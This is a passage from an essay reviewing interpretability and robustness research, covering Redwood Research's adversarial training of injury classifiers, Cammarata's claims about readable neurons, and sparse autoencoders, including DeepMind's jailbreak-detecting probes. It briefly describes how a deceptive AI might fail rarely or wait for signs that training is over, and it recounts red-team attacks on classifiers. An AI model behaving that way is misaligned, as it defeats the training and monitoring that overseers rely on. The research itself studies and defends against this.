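The team also tried training a language model to write the attacks. They rewarded it for stories on which two classifiers disagreed, but often they disagreed merely because one had wrongly rejected a harmless story, and the model's stories were too similar. Shlegeris had noticed a more general obstacle in 2021, which is that any automatic method that can spot the classifier's mistakes could also be added to the classifier to prevent them.

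### What the training changed

Redwood measured how often the system failed on ordinary stories and how long people took to make it fail when they tried. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, the project's leader, loosely matched these measures to two ways a deceptive AI system might misbehave. It could fail at random, so rarely that nobody would see it in training, or it could wait for an unusual situation that showed training was over.

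| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs on ordinary stories (95% interval) | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |
| Minutes for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 | 44 |

On ordinary stories, the system was already very reliable before any adversarial training. About 2.4% of the generator's sentences described an injury, and the first classifier cut that rate roughly 800-fold, mainly by being strict. It rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which discarded about a quarter of the harmless ones, yet people liked the filtered stories almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues were unsure whether this would work as well outside story writing.

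The three rounds of attack made no measurable difference to how the classifiers performed on ordinary stories. Each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 examples, which is too few to tell them apart. If the true rates were 3.0 and 2.2 per 100,000, Redwood would have needed about six million labelled outputs from each system for a good chance of detecting the difference. At the price it gave for labelling, that would have cost about $4 million. Using random sampling to check for ten nines of reliability (99.99999999%) would be infeasible.

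Contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure after the training. The final classifier also resisted most attacks written against earlier versions, while attacks written against it worked almost as well on those versions. This suggests that training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. But one reader of the results had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and thought that the first doubling was probably the easiest. The time needed to find a failure would have to double about twelve more times, from 26 minutes, to reach a year of full-time work.

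Even the doubling is hard to interpret. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a passing hint that a character's father had died. One of Redwood's own researchers, using the tool, took about an hour to get a far clearer failure past the classifier, in which a character's "heart exploded, and he died instantly". Redwood later suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was. Another mistake made the classifier look less robust than it was. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, the people labelling the test examples could not answer "unsure", so many doubtful cases counted as failures.

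### Redwood's own verdict

Redwood's first announcement was more optimistic than these results justified. In it, Redwood pointed out that finding a failure by random sampling would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do much better than random sampling. Redwood then ran that comparison and found that the tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

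In a September 2022 follow-up, the team said it had fallen well short of its target and regretted giving a misleading impression. It also added a correction to the original announcement. Shlegeris and Greenblatt look back on these events in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, where Shlegeris recalls that Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff and felt pressure to seem strong and competent. Many people complained about the announcement, and he found Holden Karnofsky's criticism the most helpful.

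The follow-up attributed the problems to the task and the execution, not the idea. The classifier was too small to learn much from a few thousand attacks. Without the very strict threshold, it would have classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most were not. The contractors had been told to get the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst failures. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks.

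The task was criticised because a model could fail just by not understanding the story. Redwood worries about disasters that require skill, such as a system breaking into a data centre and deceiving its operators, and a system able to do that should also be able to refrain. A larger model would have made fewer mistakes about injuries, but this would have taught the team little about preventing deliberate harm.

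The project had so many flaws that the team did not think it had established even a negative result. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* later presented it to general readers as a chance to test whether an AI can learn the boundaries of a category from examples. But testing a model too small to learn from its examples can't show whether a larger one would learn the category.

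By Lakatos's standard, explanations like these count as progress only if they lead to successful new predictions. If execution and the choice of task were the main problems, a simpler task should have gone better. Redwood then tried tasks that a computer could check, still without limiting the attacker. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor who advised this work, said the team made less progress than it wanted and stopped after several months. That is some evidence against the team's diagnosis, though Steinhardt attributed part of the delay to the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research.

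### Could Redwood have known?

A critical 2023 review of Redwood called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Almost a decade of work on image classifiers had brought little success even against tiny changes to images, and Redwood had chosen an attacker with no limits. The reviewers thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading more of this work and talking to experts.

Steinhardt replied that people could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that fails. Colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects because they expected them to fail. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but was too slow to see that its methods would not work. The reviewers then said they did not object to the choice of problem either.

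The reviewers' evidence existed in 2021, so their criticism is not just hindsight. Anyone who knew the record of image defences should have given Redwood a low chance of reaching ten nines. But that record was less discouraging than it looks, because Redwood's filter could reject many harmless sentences with almost no downside, whereas an image classifier normally has to give an answer every time. Another commenter thought that earlier work on deliberately difficult text was a better comparison than images. The reviewers also did not predict the faults that Redwood found, such as borderline training examples, and they wrote after Redwood had published its account of the failure.

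Given what was known at the time, the project was probably worth starting. Few people were then working on rare but catastrophic failures of language models, and a success might have produced methods that could be used on more dangerous systems. It is harder to say whether the project should have been so large. All of Redwood's technical staff, about six people, worked on it at first, and the number grew for six months before falling to four. Shlegeris now thinks they should have assumed they would do their first project badly and chosen one that took a month. He says this knowing the outcome, but a new team could have expected to make beginners' mistakes. He also remembers plenty of small, useful safety projects that nobody had tried, so the team was giving up a good alternative.

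### What a stated goal settles

Redwood's goal was specific enough that people can check whether Redwood reached it. Shlegeris wrote in 2021 that people should be unable to find failures, and after the paper came out, a researcher found a glaring one in about 40 minutes. MIRI's aim of becoming less confused could not be checked in the same way. Making the goal public probably also made it easier for readers to object to the first announcement, and for Redwood to correct it within months.

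The team already knew about accidental failures at the time of its 2021 announcement, so it is fair to criticise its later decision to count them without relying on hindsight. In that announcement, Shlegeris described a story in which the classifier apparently missed an injury because it did not understand the text. The team did not count such cases as failures at that stage, but the finished study did.

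The decision to continue looks less sound. Shlegeris recalls that in late 2021, months before the paper appeared, Redwood decided that the project had gone pretty well and made adversarial training one of its two main directions. He now calls that "perhaps a little premature". If Redwood had agreed on a condition for continuing, such as making failures take ten times as long to find by a certain date, it would have been harder to mistake effort for success.

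Redwood released its data and models, but Shlegeris considers the project "quite unimpactful". In 2025 Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs. As in Redwood's project, people test the classifiers by trying to get past them. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, who worked on them, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and Perez said it had not been very influential. So Redwood was early to an approach that others later found useful, but it seems to have had little influence on their work.

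A single project is a poor test of the idea behind it. Redwood's classifier was too small, trained on the wrong examples and rarely updated, and any one of these faults might have made it fail. To find out which one mattered, someone would have had to fix them one at a time and rerun the project, and few teams will do that after a disappointing result.

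## Explaining neural networks neuron by neuron

In 2020 Nick Cammarata helped launch an effort to explain neural networks one neuron at a time, which he later gave up on. By 2023 he and much of the field thought it could not work. In October 2026 he defended the approach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and other researchers dispute it. But if he is even partly right, the usual account of why this agenda failed is mistaken.

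### Studying a network's own parts

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a number called its activation. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and five colleagues, proposed studying neurons and their connections much as biologists study cells. Researchers would find out what each neuron responds to, then read the weights to see how later neurons combine the activations of earlier ones. The essay called a group of connected neurons a circuit.

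Most of the early work was on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In one circuit, a neuron that detected cars combined the activations of neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responded more strongly when the windows were above the wheels. To learn what a neuron responded to, researchers collected the pictures that activated it most. They also used a program to adjust an artificial picture until the neuron's activation was as high as possible.

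Many neurons made no sense when studied this way. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated functions. They found almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret.

The car circuit raised a further difficulty. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread across neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the signal there so that later neurons could recover it, and *Zoom In* introduced this idea as superposition.

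### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues developed the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks on artificial data. A simple case has two neurons and three concepts, with each concept stored as a pair of activations:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

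A later neuron checks for a concept by multiplying the current activations by that concept's pair, number by number, and adding the results. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −1/2 for B and C, so treating negative values as zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, each gives a weaker signal of 1/2. But if each concept is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide only about 0.03% of the time. The network therefore stores a third concept with very little loss of accuracy.

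The first neuron would be confusing on its own because its activation changes for all three concepts. The arrangement is also arbitrary, since rotating all three pairs by the same angle would work just as well. On this theory, knowing which concepts share a neuron reveals almost nothing about how the network treats them. Researchers would first have to separate the concepts, and they built sparse autoencoders to do this.

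Two measurements from 2023 seemed to show conclusively that most neurons could not be explained individually. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata had started a project in which one language model explained the neurons of another, then tried to predict their activations from the explanation. By the project's most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

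### The examples reexamined

Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao 高, 2026) describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. The old program could draw anything that raised the neuron's activation. The training pictures included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur, which researchers mistook for what the neuron detected.

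The team kept the program closer to how real pictures activate the network. They also looked for what suppressed the neuron most. Fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

The supposed dog neurons had a similar explanation. According to Gao, they detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, as a car does from the front. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car from that combination of neurons, and Cammarata says none does. This was the only such circuit Cammarata ever saw, and as far as he knows nobody has published a second one. Elhage and colleagues had shown that small networks can use superposition, but the evidence that InceptionV1 did so depended heavily on this one case.

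Nearly the whole last layer was hard to interpret, which two misread examples would not explain. Cammarata blames the network's design for making its later layers learn badly. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to the design, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

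In a harsher test that Gao describes, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All signals had to pass through these ten neurons, and all ten were still interpretable. One detected curves and loops at angles that ten separate neurons had previously covered.

This is evidence against the idea that any shortage of neurons makes concepts overlap. But in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, concepts overlapped mainly when each one was rare. Curves appear in most pictures, so the theory does not clearly predict much overlap in a layer that detects them. A test on a layer that handles thousands of rare objects would be more informative.

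Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated uses, although each step followed naturally from the one before.

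The risk with this explanation is that a clever person can connect almost any two things in a few steps. The explanation becomes testable if the steps have to appear in the right order during training. Cammarata says he has seen them appear in that order wherever he has looked, including in the least legible neurons of a retrained InceptionV1. He suggested the idea in a subsection of a 2021 paper, before he had watched any neurons develop.

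### Neurons in language models

A neuron in many current language models calculates

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Here x is the neuron's input, and training fixes the lists of numbers g, u and w. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative, so it works like a gate. When the gate is open, the activation a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on u·x. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

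From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%.

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, followed the essay with a technical paper in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). The paper tested three ways in which neurons might have turned out to be unusable:

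1. The model might depend on many weak activations at once. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero for each token, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.
2. A neuron might play many different roles. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.
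3. Short descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

They also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Writing such text by luck is harder than telling passages that strongly activate a neuron from random ones, where a loose description may be enough. For example, a neuron for Colorado might pass the 95% test with the description "American states".

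The paper's conclusions are somewhat milder than the essay's title. It accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and claims only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions. Its results are best for the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found related results. In January 2026, nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases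 it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

### What the percentages depend on

The rise from 1.7% to 90% looks enormous, but the two figures measure different things in different models.

| Source | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | One-layer language model | A person's rating, 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
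| OpenAI's automated study, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Explanation predicts activations well | About 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Description distinguishes activating text from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap | Models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of cases or fewer |

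These figures don't show how much of the change comes from better tools, how much from cleaner models and how much from easier tests. Running the 2023 tests on new models, and the new tests on GPT-2 XL, would help separate these causes.

Cammarata himself warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, which could be counted as one topic or several. When he looked more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were relatively small. The audit's tool also made mistakes in the other direction, such as counting unrelated jobs for a neuron about the Titanic. Because the tool only looked at earlier text, it missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

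Other recent work, such as *NeuronScope* (2026), still starts from the premise that many neurons are mixed, responding to several distinct patterns. Its explanations separate these patterns, and in three open models they matched the activations better than explanations written in a single pass. That does not necessarily contradict Cammarata, because the patterns could all derive from one original job. Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends heavily on how different its patterns must be to count as separate jobs.

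The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted interpretability to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, attempts to get past a model's safety training, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

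Goodfire's figures on weak activations came from one model, so the pseudonymous inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading the largest model's neurons for a single token would take more than three days at one second each.

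This objection is about the amount there is to read, not whether each neuron is legible. Larger models may have clear parts and still be harder to understand as a whole, although AI agents could do much of the reading. inneratom-ai also found that the model Goodfire used keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%, if the count includes an expert that is always on. In two other mixture-of-experts models, it found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but it had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model.

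A more basic worry is that people can find convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. Several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Goodfire's successful predictions partly address this worry, because a merely plausible explanation should not predict new activations. It would still be useful to know how the same agents score on an untrained network.

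Some prominent researchers remain unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

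Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space, but not in the neurons that read from the stream and write to it. If so, Elhage and colleagues described a real phenomenon, and the mistake was to assume that it made neurons unreadable.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports on OpenAI's talks with the company. According to *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, also in The Information, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to outside checks. Shone and Dunlap did their study at Anthropic, an investor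 in Goodfire, so it is not a completely independent check.

### Was it a mistake to start, or to leave?

Opinions of the 2020 decision to study neurons have changed since it was made. In 2024, a critic could have called it naive, citing the theory of superposition and two sets of poor scores. By late 2026, another critic could say that the people who stopped studying neurons were the naive ones. Both would be judging the same decision by the latest results, which in the second critic's case are only weeks old.

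Starting this work in 2020 was a good bet. Nobody knew whether individual neurons could be understood, a small group could find out using an existing model, and success would have given people a direct way to study what networks do. Researchers had reported contrary evidence by 2016, in the form of neurons with seemingly unrelated responses, but it did not show that most neurons were like that. *Zoom In* openly presented its own most troublesome example.

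Leaving was also defensible given what was known at the time, though less clearly. Suppose that in 2022 someone thought neurons were equally likely to be tangled or legible. Tangled neurons would have received low scores, say, 95% of the time. Legible neurons might have received them half the time, because the tools were weak. The low scores of 2023 should then have raised the probability that neurons were tangled from 50% to about 66%, which is enough to prefer another method but not to rule this one out.

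Some reasons for doubt were already available. Anyone could have noticed that the main evidence from a real network was a single circuit, or asked whether newer image models had the same problem as one from 2014. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, listed three other ways a neuron could come to respond to unrelated things. For example, a network with two neurons might store one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

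But it would be unfair to expect people in 2023 to have known the results of 2026. Cammarata relied on AI agents that could run large numbers of experiments, and no such agents existed in 2023. His own study had found 1.7% with the best tools he had, so he had more reason than most to be pessimistic.

Researchers changed their views quickly when the bad results came in, but were slower to ask whether the results would hold up with better tools. Some kept working on neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite studies from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and Arora and colleagues had their result well before Cammarata's essay drew attention to the question. The revival owes a good deal to people who never entirely accepted the consensus.

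People who studied neurons and people who turned to sparse autoencoders both wanted to explain a network by its internal computations, and disagreed only about which parts to use. Using parts that are easy to interpret would not guarantee useful explanations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. These results are encouraging for a method that needs no extra training, but simpler tools still do better at some practical tasks, as they did when compared with sparse autoencoders.

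If the field made a mistake, it was probably that too many people left. In the earlier example of 20 researchers choosing between two methods, nine should still work on the less likely method even if its chance is 34% and the other's is 66%. The real choice was less stark because both methods might work, but probably too few researchers kept studying neurons.

The verdict on explaining networks neuron by neuron could change again soon. inneratom-ai plans to have neurons labelled to test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. Anyone who thinks the answer is already obvious could write down the percentage they expect before the results appear.

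## Sparse autoencoders and the aim of complete reverse-engineering

Individual neurons seemed unreadable, but most interpretability researchers still wanted to explain whole networks, so they looked for better units of analysis. From 2023 the main candidate was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a few items from a large dictionary. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025 and had stopped aiming for complete explanations by the end of that year. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026.

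### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers attach an SAE to one point in a model, where the activity for each token is a list of numbers x. The items in the SAE's dictionary are known as latents. The SAE first calculates how active each latent is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds x by multiplying each latent's direction dᵢ by its activation and adding up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

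Training adjusts e, c, d and b to make this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The remaining term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and is weighted by λ. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

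In the earlier example, two neurons store three concepts, A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2) and C = (−1/2, −√3/2). If an SAE's latents have exactly these directions, it can rebuild the activity (2, 0) perfectly as either 2A or 3A + B + C, because A, B and C add up to zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for 2A and 0.5 for 3A + B + C, so training favours 2A, which uses only one concept. But 1.95A gives the lowest loss, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error it introduces. An SAE therefore gives up some accuracy even when its dictionary is perfect.

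Real dictionaries are much larger. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized language model. Researchers interpret latents with the same methods they use for neurons, such as having another language model describe what activates them.

The sparsity penalty can also produce latents that match no sensible concept. Suppose a model stores "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), so that a sentence about a dog gives (1, 1). Using one latent for each concept incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them needs an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an "animal" latent that responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Smith and colleagues list it among the flaws they doubt anyone can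 completely fix.

### What researchers hoped for

An SAE finds its latents without anyone first choosing which concepts to look for, so it might reveal something in a model that nobody had thought to check for. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* described what might become possible if researchers overcame superposition, and SAEs looked like a way to overcome it. In the best case described in *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), every latent would have one clear meaning, and researchers could replace each part of a model with its latents and follow the computation from start to finish.

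Some people hoped to use the complete list for safety, a plan that Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calls "enumerative safety". The list would have to be exhaustive and very accurate, since any concept it left out could be a dangerous one.

Early results were encouraging because SAEs found far more structure than expected by chance and still worked on much larger models. But researchers had no list of a real model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so they couldn't easily tell how well SAEs worked. They mostly compared designs by how accurately each one reconstructed the model's activations with a given number of active latents.

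### DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to support ambitious uses, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about and that seemed to suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training.

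The test compared two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A linear probe multiplies each number in x by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with the activations of a few latents.

The team predicted that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, such as prompts in one class ending in a bracket more often. A probe limited to a few clear concepts should be less likely to learn such coincidences.

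For training, the team took harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another, and added four kinds of jailbreak to the harmful ones. It turned some prompts into innocent tasks that still looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution examples, which test how well a probe works on unfamiliar input, came from different collections and used two other jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for checking the probes on similar prompts, and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

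The linear probe distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. The chance that it scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one was 1.0 on the training and validation examples and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

The SAE probes did worse, and the pattern of results was the opposite of the one predicted. A probe that used only the best single latent could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents could fit them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

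The team wondered whether its SAEs did worse because they had been trained on ordinary text instead of real conversations with the chatbot. Retraining them on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well as retraining the old ones.

The SAE's reconstruction had also lost some of the information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activity x, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on similar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 after retraining on chat data. So a reconstruction can look nearly perfect on familiar prompts and still lack information that matters on new ones.

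SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones was responding to question marks, and this worked only because none of the harmful prompts were questions. The team removed differences like this before the final comparison, and doing so probably helped the linear probe as well. The published scores therefore understate what SAEs contributed, although another group had found similar flaws with simpler methods.

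The report that the team had expected the opposite result is fairly believable, since hindsight usually distorts remembered predictions in the other direction.

### What the result was evidence about

Marks objected that the team had tested a general idea about classifiers, that they generalise better when they can use only a few sensible concepts, rather than SAEs in particular. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept the model uses, might not give better probes, he argued. He therefore thought the failure should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, but he also saw no strong reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task.

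Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this test was not the only reason the team changed direction. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, their flaws had become clearer, and the successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He also thought that SAEs, if they were worth using on practical grounds, should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests. He would have been satisfied with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but the large gap suggested to him that either harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts or the SAEs had failed to find it.

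Marks seems to be right about the test, and Smith and colleagues partly agree. They wrote that they had become much less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Harmful intent might depend on many concepts at once, or on the judgement of whoever labelled the examples. The SAEs might also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training could fix. The results don't show which of these explanations apply.

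One reader suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the labels. A linear probe would then learn the labellers' concept, while an SAE might correctly find the model's. To test this, researchers would have to predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the labels.

Nanda's point about combining results is also sound. Suppose someone thought SAEs were equally likely to be a breakthrough, which would beat simpler methods on 60% of suitable tasks, or a niche tool, which would beat them on 10%. A single loss lowers the probability of a breakthrough from 50% to about 31%, and four independent losses lower it to about 4%. Smith and colleagues could cite negative results from other groups on probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), steering model behaviour and detecting deception. One flaw in current SAEs could explain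 several of these four results, so they were not fully independent and 4% is probably too low. But changing course was reasonable after several such results, even though none was decisive.

Marks also pointed to a use where SAEs might still have an advantage. A classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may learn to rely on gender, and there may be no examples that separate gender from profession. Marks and colleagues had shown that people could pick out the latents related to gender and switch them off. Hardly any other method works without such examples. Deleting certain words was later found to do well on the same task, which made the demonstration less impressive, though the argument still holds for harder cases.

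Marks said he had never expected a complete list of concepts. He quoted his notes from April 2024, in which he had suggested that a rough understanding might already be enough for some safety uses. He accepted that people who had hoped for enumerative safety now had good reason to change their minds.

### Random networks and known features

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested the scores that people had used to judge SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the right ones.

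In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, particularly for the largest model. When Heap and colleagues replaced the model's input with fresh noise for every word, the score fell almost to chance. The scores therefore measured something real but probably simple. A latent that responds to one particular word is easy to describe, and a random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity.

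SAEs may still find something real in trained models. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random copies, as one would expect if the trained models' later latents represented more abstract concepts. The scores also separated trained models from random ones better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that an SAE has found what a model learned, and they recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks. Méloux and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for interpretability methods in general.

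Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs in an artificial setting where the correct features were already known, and the SAEs recovered 9% of them. The figure may not carry over exactly to real models, which can be easier or harder than an artificial test. But a plan that needs an exhaustive list of features can't rely on a method that missed most of them in this test.

### The team's own hindsight

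Looking back in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". The team had measured progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and had found designs that improved this score. But nobody could say how low the error had to be, or what a lower but still imperfect error would allow people to do. The team felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activity readable, which was its original reason for working on them.

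Nanda and colleagues think they would have learned much faster from what they call proxy tasks. These are practical tests, such as finding an aim that someone has hidden in a model, whose results would change a researcher's mind about the final goal.

The team wrote this after the outcome was known, and it had some reason to blame the lack of proxy tasks because it was arguing for a new approach built around them. But Bushnaq (2024) warned at the time, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that replacing a model's activity at one layer with the best SAE's reconstruction usually made the model much worse. Its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

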